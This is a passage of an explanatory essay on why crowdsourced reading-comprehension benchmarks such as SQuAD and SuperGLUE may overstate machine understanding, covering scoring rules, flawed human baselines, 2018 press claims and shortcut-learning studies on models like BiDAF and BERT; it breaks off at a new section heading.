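# Why crowdsourced reading-comprehension benchmarks may fail to measure human-level language understanding

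## What is a crowdsourced reading-comprehension benchmark, and how is it scored?

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a test that researchers use to compare computer programs. Each item consists of a passage, a question about it and one or more reference answers. The program receives the passage and question and returns an answer, which a fixed rule compares with the reference answers. The program's score is its average over thousands of items. In a crowdsourced benchmark, crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform, write the questions. The best-known example is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, released in 2016. HotpotQA, from 2018, extends the format to questions meant to require facts from two paragraphs.

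Since 2018, the best models have scored higher on SQuAD than the recorded human score. Whether this means they understand text as people do depends on how the test was made and what the score measures.

In 2013, the Microsoft researcher Christopher Burges proposed a definition that Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020) repeat in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*. Under this definition, a machine comprehends a passage if, for any question about it that most native speakers would get right, it can give an answer those speakers would accept. A benchmark contains only a finite sample of such questions, so much depends on who wrote them and under what instructions.

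Early question sets were small. In 1999 Hirschman and colleagues put together 600 real comprehension questions for third to sixth graders. Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013), in *MCTest*, turned to crowdworkers, who wrote 660 short stories with four multiple-choice questions each. After screening workers with grammar tests and grading the stories, the researchers judged the result as good as a set they had edited by hand, at a tenth of the editing cost. But 2,640 questions were still too few to train the statistical models of the day, which needed a very large number of examples. Software could generate questions in bulk by blanking out a name in a news summary, and one such set, drawn from CNN and the Daily Mail, had 1.4 million questions. A 2016 analysis found that these required less reasoning than people had supposed.

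Crowdwork promised hundreds of thousands of human-written questions at low cost. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, give another reason to use it. Researchers who write their own test items tend to favour the linguistic phenomena they already study, and they control the data used to judge their own systems. Non-experts working from short guidelines introduce less of this bias. Collecting questions that people ask in real life is no easy substitute, because people don't naturally write a passage and a question about it as a pair, and the questions they type into a search product reflect what they think it can handle.

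### Making SQuAD

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* from English Wikipedia articles. They ranked the articles by PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page, and drew 536 at random from the top 10,000. Dropping paragraphs shorter than 500 characters left 23,215. They then split the articles at random, using 80% for training models, 10% for development (checking a model while its builders are still adjusting it) and 10% for the final test.

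The team then recruited workers to write questions through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers had to be in the United States or Canada and have completed at least 1,000 tasks, with 97% of their work approved. Each worker read a paragraph, typed up to five questions about it, and highlighted the answer to each one in the text. The pay was $9 an hour and the recommended pace was four minutes per paragraph, which works out to 60 cents a paragraph, or 12 cents a question for a worker who wrote all five. The researchers encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words, repeated this reminder above every paragraph, and disabled copy and paste. The workers produced 107,785 questions with answers.

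A worker who has four minutes to read a passage and write five questions has an average of 48 seconds per question, and so has good reason to ask about one fact in one sentence.

In the last stage, other workers answered the development and test questions. They saw an article's paragraphs and questions without the original answers, and marked the shortest stretch of text that answered each question, at a suggested rate of five questions in two minutes. Every development and test question has at least three answers. The extra answers make the scoring more lenient and were also used to calculate the human score. For 2.6% of the questions, at least one of these workers thought the paragraph contained no answer.

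The rule that every answer must be a span, a continuous stretch of the passage, made grading simple. It also narrowed what workers could ask. Rajpurkar and colleagues accept that such questions are more constrained than the interpretative ones on advanced school tests, though they point to the variety of the answers: about a third are names, a fifth are dates and other numbers, and most of the rest are ordinary noun phrases, with some verb phrases and clauses. (SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 successor, added questions that the passage does not answer.)

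To see how much reasoning the questions need, Rajpurkar and colleagues hand-labelled four from each of the 48 development articles, 192 in all, allowing more than one label per question. In 64.1%, the sentence with the answer had a different grammatical structure from the question. In 33.3%, the two were linked by synonyms, such as "called" in the question and "referred to" in the passage, and in 9.1% linking them required some knowledge of the world. Only 13.6% required the reader to combine sentences, which could mean just working out what a "they" refers to. The remaining label, for questions with a disputed or non-unique answer, applied to 6.1%.

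By the SQuAD team's own count, most of the dataset tests whether a reader can find the right sentence despite a change of wording and pick out the right phrase. Finding the sentence was the easier part for the team's simple baseline, a logistic regression model that used features such as word overlap and grammatical links. It picked the correct sentence 79.3% of the time but reached an F1 score of only 51.0. The baseline also did worse the more the grammar of the question differed from that of the passage, while people's scores held steady. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested that the size of this drop could show whether a model generalises in the right way, an early form of a test that critics later applied to much stronger systems.

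### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two scoring rules, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match, or EM, is the share of answers identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the fraction of the model's words that also occur in the reference, with recall, the fraction of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer:

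F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention that one person highlighted "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the only reference and a model returns the shorter one, exact match gives 0. Without "the", the reference has four words and the model's answer has two, both in the reference, so precision is 2/2 = 1 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, which researchers usually write as 67 out of 100. When a question has several references, the scorer keeps the highest F1, and the benchmark's F1 is the average over all questions. If any other worker had highlighted just "monsoon trough", the same answer would have earned full marks on both exact match and F1.

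Neither rule accounts for meaning. In an invented example, the reference is "south of the river" and the model answers "north of the river". Once "the" is removed, two of the three words on each side match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 67. This wrong answer gets the same score as the answer that harmlessly left out "movement of".

The rules can also be far too strict, especially with models that phrase answers freely. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models from 2023 and 2024 on four reading-comprehension sets, including HotpotQA, and compared the automatic scores with human judgments of 1,288 answers. Exact match correlated with those judgments at only 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. When a second language model marked the answers, the best of the three tried reached 0.85. Exact match typically rejected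 answers such as "38 years" when the reference was "38". On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1 on exact match, while the best automatic judge marked 84.6% of its answers correct.

Exact match is still widely used. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring and 40.7% used only exact matching.

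### Where a model gets its practice

Teams competing on SQuAD trained a model on its training questions and reported the model's score on its test questions. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Kearns traces this convention of separate training and test portions to the American defence research agency DARPA in the late 1980s. SQuAD's makers kept the test questions secret as a safeguard, and teams submitted runnable code for official scoring, as Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang describe in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (2017).

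Keeping the test set secret stops a team from memorising it, but does not remove habits that the training and test questions share. SQuAD puts different articles in its training and test sets, but both sets use Wikipedia articles and questions from workers given the same instructions, pay and time. If those workers tend to reuse a distinctive word from the answer sentence in their questions, they do so in both sets, and a model that learns to look for that word will do well on questions it has never seen.

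*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the mechanism with a toy example, a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes could also appear in the other corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position and ignored shape. A test drawn from the same pool as the training data could not have revealed this, because a rule based on position would pass it as well as a rule based on shape.

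How far the worry applies depends on the kind of model. BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built at Google, is the standard case of a fine-tuned model. It first learned general patterns of English by filling in hidden words in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and then trained further on SQuAD's own questions. For this second step the researchers added only two lists of adjustable numbers, a start vector S and an end vector E. BERT turns each word i of the passage into a vector T_i that reflects its context, including the question. The probability that the answer begins at word i is

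P_start(i) = exp(S · T_i) / Σ_j exp(S · T_j)

and the formula for the last word is the same with E in place of S. The model returns the span from i to j with the highest value of S · T_i + E · T_j, provided that j does not come before i. It writes nothing of its own. It points at a place in the passage, and the practice questions teach it where crowdworkers tend to begin and end their highlights. The best version, a combination of seven models, reached an F1 of 93.2, against 91.2 recorded for people.

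Unlike a fine-tuned model, a large language model (LLM) is usually tested without any training on the benchmark's own questions. It has learned to predict the next word over an enormous body of text, and the tester gives it the passage, the question and an instruction. It therefore has far less opportunity to pick up the habits of SQuAD's question writers, but it also has no practice in shortening its answers to the form they prefer, which is part of why it scores so poorly on exact match. Its scores can also be unreliable because the text it learned from may include the test questions and their answers, a problem known as contamination. Evidence that fine-tuned models exploit some cue in a dataset does not automatically apply to LLMs, and finding no problem in one kind of model does not rule out problems in the other.

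### From a score to an ability

Nobody can observe intelligence or extraversion directly, so a psychologist who builds a test for such a trait has to show that the test measures it. A test that does so has construct validity. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that the question of construct validity arises whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of an attribute that can't be measured directly, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies this passage to AI. For benchmarks, Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the test is supposed to measure. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the result. In SQuAD, the phenomenon is reading comprehension, the task is to mark a span in a Wikipedia paragraph, and the metrics are exact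 match and F1. The strongest version of the claim is that a program that matches the human score understands text as well as people do.

Few researchers state the claim outright, but milder versions are common. Stanford teachers told students in a project handout from SQuAD's third year that the task "provides a measure for how well systems can 'understand' text". According to Kearns, researchers often report benchmark results as if they were a model's general capabilities. Following Schlangen, *Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes what a benchmark is said to measure from what its items test. Bowman and Dahl similarly distinguish a task, which is a skill, from a benchmark, which is a specific set of items with a metric. They see no general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task, so researchers can only try to strengthen the link.

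Linking a benchmark score to human-level reading comprehension requires, among other things, a sound measure of human performance. SQuAD's human score came from marking one crowdworker's answer against other crowdworkers' answers. A model that exceeds this score has outperformed people only to the extent that the score reflects how well people read.

A benchmark must also, as Bowman and Dahl ask, prevent systems from reaching near-human scores without the language skills it is meant to test. This is hard to guarantee. Sugawara and colleagues discuss a children's story in which a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps, wanders off and finally goes into a forest. To answer where the princess wandered after escaping, a reader ought to connect the escape with the climb and work out who "she" is. But someone who only looked for the name of a place might well give the same answer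 and get the same score.

A benchmark may also cover only part of comprehension. Sugawara and colleagues use a model from psychology in which readers build three layers of understanding: the words and grammar, the individual statements and the connections between them, and a coherent picture of the situation that draws on what the reader already knows. As an example of a question that tests the third layer, they ask what would have happened in a story if the mother had been awake. SQuAD would have excluded this question because it requires every answer to be a span of the passage, and this answer appears nowhere in the story. In 2020, they judged that most existing datasets had difficulty testing the third layer. A perfect score on a test that omits this layer would be little evidence of whether a model has it.

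Finally, the reference answers have to be right. Ho and colleagues checked 200 questions from their four datasets by hand and had to discard 39 because the reference answer was wrong. Some such errors come from careless marking and others from vague instructions, but Bowman and Dahl point out that competent readers can also disagree. For example, most American English speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some regulators have said that it does. Collecting several answers per question helps to expose such cases, as SQuAD's three do to some extent, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that even for a simple labelling task, ten judgments on each of 500,000 items would cost over $1 million.

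## What was compared when models were said to read as well as people?

In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft reported that their systems had beaten people at SQuAD. Their exact-match scores were 82.44 and 82.65, respectively, while the recorded human score was 82.304. Microsoft said its AI could answer questions about a document "as well as a human". Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story, reported Alibaba's claim that no machine had outdone a real person in such a contest before. CNN said computers were "getting better than humans at reading".

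On the 9,533 test questions, Alibaba's system gave only 13 more matching answers than people did, and Microsoft's gave only 33 more. Bloomberg wrote that Alibaba's system had faced more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is used for training. Both systems still trailed people on F1. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), no system passed the human F1 of 91.22 until September 2018.

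Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, said that machines could now answer objective questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy. The SQuAD paper has a similar sample question, "What causes precipitation to fall?", about a passage in which precipitation "falls under gravity". The expected answer is "gravity". A program can find that word by locating the phrase about falling, without being able to explain what causes rain.

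Researchers objected at once. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned of "grossly misleading reports" in a post that The Next Web reprinted, and said the test showed only that machines could highlight relevant passages. Percy Liang, who helped create SQuAD, said that even elementary-school comprehension exercises are harder, because they often ask why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise. *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), a fact-check by the British charity Full Fact, rejected CNN's claim. It quoted Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, who said SQuAD's creators had tested people "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities".

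Goldberg's account understates the makers' responsibility, because they set the human benchmark that companies and reporters later said machines had passed. In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote that they had collected extra answers partly to get "an indication of human performance", and their abstract compared the human score with their own model's. In April 2017, Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote that the challenge of "rivaling human-level performance" was still open.

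### How SQuAD's makers arrived at a human score

The human score on SQuAD combines answers from many crowdworkers, each of whom dealt with one article at a time, and no one took the whole test. Rajpurkar and colleagues took the three or more answers that workers had given to each test question, treated the second as the human answer and used the rest as reference answers. Full Fact calculated that the workers had 24 seconds and earned six cents per answer. It contrasted this with the $1 million prize that two former champions competed for against IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

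Most of the mismatches between workers were about where an answer begins and ends, as in the monsoon trough example. This is largely why the people in the 2016 paper scored 86.8 on F1 but only 77.0 on exact match. In other cases, workers gave entirely different answers. Full Fact describes a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, to which one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two others answered "Scottish Parliament building". All three answers are sensible, but "Edinburgh" shares no words with the other two, so it lowered the human score on both measures.

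*FQuAD* (2020), which introduced a French counterpart to SQuAD, reports a similar gap under a fairer procedure. The researchers scored each of the three human answers in turn against the other two and averaged the results. People scored 92.1 on F1 and 78.4 on exact match. After the dataset was enlarged, the scores on the new test set fell to 91.2 and 75.9, which the researchers took as proof that the added questions were harder. But the scores would also have fallen if the added questions had only left more room for disagreement about how much text to highlight.

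SQuAD's own human score changed too. The 2016 paper reports 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, but systems in 2018 had to beat 82.304 and 91.221. All the paper's results are for version 1.0 of the dataset, while the leaderboard used version 1.1. Rajpurkar and colleagues do not explain what they changed, but they may have replaced some poor human answers in the test set. In version 1.0, people scored 90.5 F1 on the development questions and only 86.8 on the test questions, although the team had split the articles between the two sets at random. The team's simple baseline model scored 51.0 F1 on both sets. Harder test questions would probably have lowered the model's score too, so the more likely cause is the extra answers that workers gave for the test set. Replacing some of those answers would also explain why the version 1.1 test score is close to the old development score.

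The human exact-match score rose by 5.3 points from one release to the next, and Alibaba's system beat the higher score by 0.14 points.

### The advantage of always giving the popular answer

The procedure would be biased even if every worker were careful. Suppose people read in a passage that a bridge opened "in the spring of 1932" and are asked "When did the bridge open?" The spans "1932" and "the spring of 1932" are equally good answers, but 60% of people highlight the first and 40% the second.

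Suppose that one person answers and the scorer compares the answer with those of two other people. If the person chose "1932", the answer matches unless both others chose the longer span, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the person chose the longer span, it matches unless both others chose "1932", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The chance of an exact match is therefore

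0.6 × (1 − 0.16) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.504 + 0.256 = 0.76

Now take a model that always answers "1932". The scorer compares its answer with all three people's, so it fails only when all three chose the longer span:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.936

The model scores 93.6 and the person 76, though the model understands the passage no better. If the model's answers had been compared with two people's answers, as the person's were, it would have scored 84. So 8 points of its lead come from always picking the most popular span, and the other 9.6 come from having a third reference answer to match.

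A fine-tuned model can learn from SQuAD's 87,599 training questions whether workers usually stop at the year, whereas the workers who produced the human score got no feedback. F1 reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. In the example, a mismatched answer still earns an F1 of 0.5, so the person would average 88 and the model 96.8. Real questions often have only one natural span, and on those the model has no such advantage. The example therefore shows that the scoring favors the model, but the real effect on SQuAD could be much smaller.

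Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) accepted part of this criticism in *Know What You Don't Know*, the paper that introduced SQuAD 2.0. They wrote that the original human score came from a single person's answers and probably underestimated people. For the new version, they allowed a minute per question, raised the pay from $9 to $10.50 an hour, and collected an average of 4.8 answers per question. They used the majority answer as the human one and broke ties in favor of the shorter answer. This gave a human score of 86.9 on exact match and 89.5 on F1. Voting raises the human score because a group settles on the popular span more often than one person does, but it does not make people as consistent as a model. In the bridge example, a group of five would choose "1932" only 68% of the time.

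According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a system first passed the improved human score in March 2019, ten months after the best F1 had been 66.3. (The report wrongly describes SQuAD's human readers as answering multiple-choice questions.) By June 2021, the top system on Stanford University's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard scored 4.1 points higher than people on exact match.

Another way to improve the human score is to let people practise. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tried this on themselves in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, noting that crowdworkers don't know how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes. The graduate students and postdocs on the team each answered 500 training questions and compared their answers with the reference answers. They then answered about 1,000 development questions through the same interface that the crowdworkers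 had used. Their average F1 score was 95.1, almost four points above the official human score and level with XLNet (2019), the best system the team tested.

Other measurements came out far lower. *NewsQA* (2016), which presented a rival dataset about news articles, put human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7 by a method of its own. The figures for people on the original, all-answerable SQuAD therefore cover a range of more than 14 points:

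| Measured by | Who stood for people | Questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NewsQA* | Readers marked by a different method | SQuAD, 2016 | 80.7 |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues | One crowdworker's answer per question | Version 1.0, test | 86.8 |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues | One crowdworker's answer per question | Version 1.0, development | 90.5 |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues | One crowdworker's answer per question | Version 1.1, test | 91.2 |
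| Miller and colleagues | Researchers after 500 practice questions | Version 1.1, development | 95.1 |

The date when machines caught up depends on which human score is used. BERT's best version, with an F1 of 93.2, was two points ahead of the crowdworkers in 2018 but would have been about two points behind the practised researchers. The researchers' score is no more representative of human readers than the crowdworkers', since few readers are machine-learning specialists who have studied the answer key's conventions. But fine-tuning also teaches a model those conventions, so the researchers are the fairer comparison. Against them, the best systems caught up in about 2019 instead of 2018, so machines did eventually match careful, trained people on SQuAD's own kind of question.

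### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Similar claims soon followed for broader collections of tests. GLUE, released in 2018, averages scores on nine English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is favourable. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on it by hiring non-experts, giving them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and taking a majority vote of five workers on each test item. The majority answers averaged 87.1, against 83.9 for the best system at the time. They called their estimate conservative because the workers had so little training, yet systems had passed it by that summer.

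SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, came out in 2019 with harder tasks. Its makers tried out candidate tasks and dropped those on which BERT already equalled a majority vote of crowdworkers. This was a sensible way to leave room for progress, but it also meant that the gap between people and machines at launch was partly a product of selection and didn't measure how far machines lagged behind in language generally. In January 2021, less than two years after SuperGLUE's release, systems passed its human average of 89.8 as well.

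### An audit of the human scores

The most thorough criticism of these comparisons is a 2023 position paper on natural language understanding (NLU) by Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* It examines how the makers of SQuAD and of each SuperGLUE task measured human performance. By then, people ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard, 8th on SuperGLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0, and the best systems beat them on six of SuperGLUE's ten parts.

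On almost every part of SuperGLUE, people and systems were scored on different sets of questions. Systems answered the full test set, while people often answered a sample of 100 items. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, that sample was 3% of the test set. People scored 89.0 and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4. With 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the system's lead could easily be luck. But a small sample doesn't systematically lower the human score, so the system's true lead could also be larger.

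Pay varied as well. Workers earned $23.75 an hour on the tasks where the SuperGLUE team measured human performance itself, but $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a set of news passages in which the reader fills in a missing name. Declerck and colleagues suggest that the low rate helps explain why the best system scored so much higher than people on ReCoRD (96.4 against 91.7). This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test with better-paid workers, so the effect of pay on the score remains a guess.

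The tasks combined human answers in different ways, and the audit's evidence on this only partly supports Declerck and colleagues' argument that the set-ups limit people and help systems. SQuAD 1.1 supports it, because its makers marked one arbitrary worker against the others. Most SuperGLUE tasks do not, because they compared systems with a majority vote, and a panel of five usually does better than a typical member. On RTE, a SuperGLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another, the human score of 93.6 came from five-person votes by workers who had first reached at least 65% on practice items. A single worker chosen at random would probably have scored lower.

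Other objections in the audit would stand even if the human scores were perfect. Developers choose tasks that a computer can mark, and so leave out much of what competent speakers do. Declerck and colleagues also expect a system with human-level understanding to explain its answers, as people can. This test is weaker than it seems because, as they concede, a system might give a right answer with a wrong explanation, and people also find some answers hard to explain.

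The audit covered fine-tuned models. Declerck and colleagues left out ChatGPT because it still scored well below people on these tests in early 2023. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, it scored 58.0, while a panel of crowdworkers scored 100. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that reason no longer holds. The audit recommends training readers properly, paying them more, recording who they were, and publishing each person's answers. This advice applies just as well to comparisons with large language models. Individual answers would let anyone compute the best and worst readers' scores or see how much a majority vote adds.

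Wei and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument about newer models in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They reviewed 115 studies that included a human baseline and judged existing methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI. They also offered a checklist for designing and reporting such studies.

None of this criticism establishes that people read better than the machines did. Declerck and colleagues write that without results from properly matched tests, "we cannot even claim the opposite". Miller and colleagues had already run something close to a matched test. They answered SQuAD's own questions and collected new ones on four kinds of text, using the original instructions and pay, adjusted for inflation. On new Wikipedia passages, the researchers scored 92.4 and XLNet scored 92.3. On Amazon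 product reviews, the researchers scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7, and none of the more than 100 SQuAD systems they tested came close to the researchers' score.

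## How can a model find the right answer without understanding the passage?

People who skim a text can often answer a question about it by looking for the right kind of phrase near the right words, and a model can do the same on tests like SQuAD. In type matching, the model picks a phrase of the kind the question calls for, such as a date for "when" or a person for "who". In word matching, it looks in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Both are shortcuts, meaning ways to reach the right answer without the ability the test's makers want to measure.

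*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives a SQuAD example in which either shortcut works. The question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage, from an article about the film *Spectre*, begins by reporting that in November 2014 hackers targeted Sony Pictures Entertainment and released details of confidential e-mails between executives. The next two sentences mention memos about the film's production and a statement from Eon Productions.

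The passage contains only one date, so type matching is enough to find "November 2014". Word matching finds the same answer, because the first sentence shares "hackers", "Sony", "Pictures" and "e-mail" with the question. That sentence doesn't mention anyone getting into an e-mail system, so a careful reader has to infer the break-in from the release of the e-mails. A program that only matches types and words would give the same answer if the passage said that hackers had "blicked" the company. BiDAF, a leading system at the time, still answered "November 2014" when Sugawara and colleagues cut the question to the single word "When".

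Many passages contain several phrases of the right type, so a model has to combine the two shortcuts. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) gives the example "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage says that building went on in many palaces and churches, then lists three examples with their dates: Krasinski Palace (1677 to 1683), Wilanow Palace (1677 to 1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688 to 1692). A reader has to connect the list to the earlier sentence about building to know what the dates mean, but a program can just take the date nearest to the church's name.

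### Leaving out the question or the passage

Researchers look for shortcuts by training and testing a model on only part of each item, which is called a partial-input baseline. If a model can answer the questions without the passage, a high score on the benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran this check on five popular datasets in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* They built passage-only models by pairing each passage with a random question, and question-only models by replacing the passage with random text that still contained the possible answers.

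On some benchmarks, models can answer many questions without seeing them. bAbI is a set of 20 tasks whose short stories and questions come from software templates. Models given only the passage got more than half the questions right on 14 of the tasks. On one task they got every question right, as did the model given both the passage and the question.

The Children's Book Test gives a model 20 consecutive sentences from a book and asks it to choose the word missing from the 21st, from ten candidates. When the missing word was a verb, a model was right 55.7% of the time without the 20 sentences and 52.5% of the time with them. For prepositions, the figures were 56.9% and 55.2%. The words around a missing preposition are usually enough to identify it, so the earlier sentences add little. They mattered more for names, where a stronger model's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 50.6% without them.

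On SQuAD, by contrast, QANet, one of the best systems of the time, had an F1 of 79.1 when given both the passage and the question, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. Kaushik and Lipton took this as a sign that SQuAD was unusually well designed.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that using the SQuAD result this way can mislead. A failed partial-input baseline rules out only shortcuts contained in one part of the item. To demonstrate this, they took sentence pairs, each with one of three labels, and added a code word to each sentence. The code words A and B together stood for one label, A and F for another, and A and D for the third. Other letters followed the same pattern, so a single code word gave no information about the label. A model given one sentence could only guess, while a model given both could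 get every item right without understanding either.

Type matching and word matching also need both the question and the passage, because the question supplies the words to look for and the passage supplies the place to look. SQuAD's good result on the partial-input check therefore doesn't rule out that a model can largely pass the test by matching.

### How far matching goes on SQuAD

Weissenborn and colleagues built a system that does little besides matching. It gives every span of up to ten words two scores. The type score depends on how well the span and its neighbouring words fit the question word, or the noun after "what" or "which". The context score depends on how many of the question's words, or words with similar meanings, occur within 5, 10 and 20 words of the span. The system returns the span with the highest total and makes almost no use of word order. Its F1 on SQuAD's development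 questions was 56.2, compared with 51.0 for the SQuAD team's baseline, which used many more hand-built features.

A second system, FastQA, processes the passage word by word with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier words. It scored an F1 of 77.1 on the test set. The best published single system at the end of 2016 scored 77.3 and had an elaborate extra stage for comparing the question with the passage.

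Much of FastQA's score came from marking each passage word with a 1 if it also occurred in the question and a 0 if it did not. This raised the plain recurrent network's score on the development questions from 58.2 to 71.8. The plain network processed the passage with no information about the question, so any hint would probably have helped. Still, this one was enough to bring a basic network within about six points of the best systems.

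Weissenborn and colleagues also examined FastQA's answers by hand. Plain matching would have produced 44 of the 50 correct answers they checked, and it accounted for 35 of 55 errors. The errors are better evidence that FastQA relied on matching, because careful reading would also have produced the correct answers. In one error, the question asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, and a sentence in the passage gave one date for the record high and another for the low. Both dates are the right type and close to words from the question, so the model had to work out which half of the sentence was about the low.

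A fixed rule does much worse than FastQA. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) wrote a program that finds the sentence most similar to the question and returns a phrase of the expected type from it. It scored an F1 of only 26.7 on SQuAD. If FastQA also relies mostly on matching, it learned to match flexibly from tens of thousands of examples, and flexible matching is harder to tell apart from reading than a fixed rule is.

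Sugawara and colleagues tried to measure how much each shortcut contributes. When they gave BiDAF only the first word of each SQuAD question, its F1 fell from 77.2 to 14.9, about the same as QANet's score with no real question. BiDAF's F1 was 25.0 with the first two words and 44.6 with the first four. So type matching alone achieves very little on SQuAD, and the Sony question is unusual. When the researchers checked 60 SQuAD questions by hand, only 10 had a single phrase that could be the answer.

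Word matching can help a model locate the answer. For 76.3% of SQuAD questions, the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The BiDAF model scored 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the others.

The researchers then classed a question as hard if its answer was outside the passage sentence most similar to the question and BiDAF scored zero when given only the question's first two words. Only 15.7% of SQuAD's questions met both conditions, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2.

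Shortcuts don't explain all of that drop. Of the 30 hard questions the researchers examined, four had more than one defensible answer, compared with one of 30 easy questions. Among the sound questions, the hard ones needed outside knowledge about twice as often as the easy ones (48% against 23%), but they did not require combining sentences any more often (17% against 23%). The samples are small, but they suggest that even SQuAD's hard questions rarely test whether a model can combine sentences.

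### Answering from damaged text

BiDAF and FastQA predate BERT, which did much better on SQuAD and might have relied less on matching. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on ten datasets and then altered the test items in 12 ways. Each alteration, called an ablation, removes something that a particular reading skill depends on. For example, if the model still answers a question correctly when the words are out of order, the question can't require understanding word order.

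| What the model received | F1 on SQuAD 1.1 | Average share of the original score kept, ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged items | 91.5 | 100% |
| Words such as "not", "every" and "if" removed | 91.0 | 98.7% |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 95.4% |
| Content words only | 80.7 | 89.2% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 78.5% |
| Every word replaced by its part of speech and a number | 61.2 | 47.4% |
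| Only the question word left in the question | 15.2 | 53.2% |

The content-words test removes words such as "the", "to" and "by", which carry much of a sentence's grammar. BERT kept 89.2% of its score on average without them. It kept 78.5% when the researchers shuffled the words in each sentence, although on SQuAD it lost almost a third. To keep the answer in one piece, the researchers cut each sentence into segments as long as the answer and shuffled the segments, so the shuffle was milder where the answer was long, because other short phrases survived too.

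Of these tests, the closest to pure word matching replaces every word with its part of speech and a number. In one SQuAD passage, "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" became noun 27, noun 28 and noun 29. A word that occurred in both the question and the passage had the same number in both. The model could use only grammatical categories, word order and repeated numbers. BERT, trained and tested on text in this form, had an F1 of 61.2 on SQuAD.

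The averages make the other datasets look easier than they are, because five of the ten are multiple-choice and a model gets some of those questions right by guessing. On MultiRC, for example, BERT scored 78.0 on the original items, 71.4 with shuffled sentences, and 57.2 without the passage or the question. It kept 92% of its score after the shuffle. But if it can score 57.2 without reading anything, then reading added 20.8 points on the original text and 14.2 on the shuffled text, so it kept only 68% of the gain from reading.

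Sugawara and colleagues also tried damaged versions of 20 SQuAD questions that BERT had answered correctly. They judged that a person could still answer 14 of them with the words shuffled within sentences, about the same share as BERT, and all 20 with only the content words. People who can piece together an answer from scrambled text can still read normal text, and the same may be true of BERT. Its success on scrambled text therefore shows that the questions don't need grammar, but leaves open whether the model can use it.

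The results were different for RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams. When the researchers shuffled the words of the whole passage, they judged that a person could answer 6 of 20 questions, but BERT answered 15 correctly. BERT was probably using something that people don't notice, perhaps a pattern in the answer options.

### The same problem in pairs of sentences

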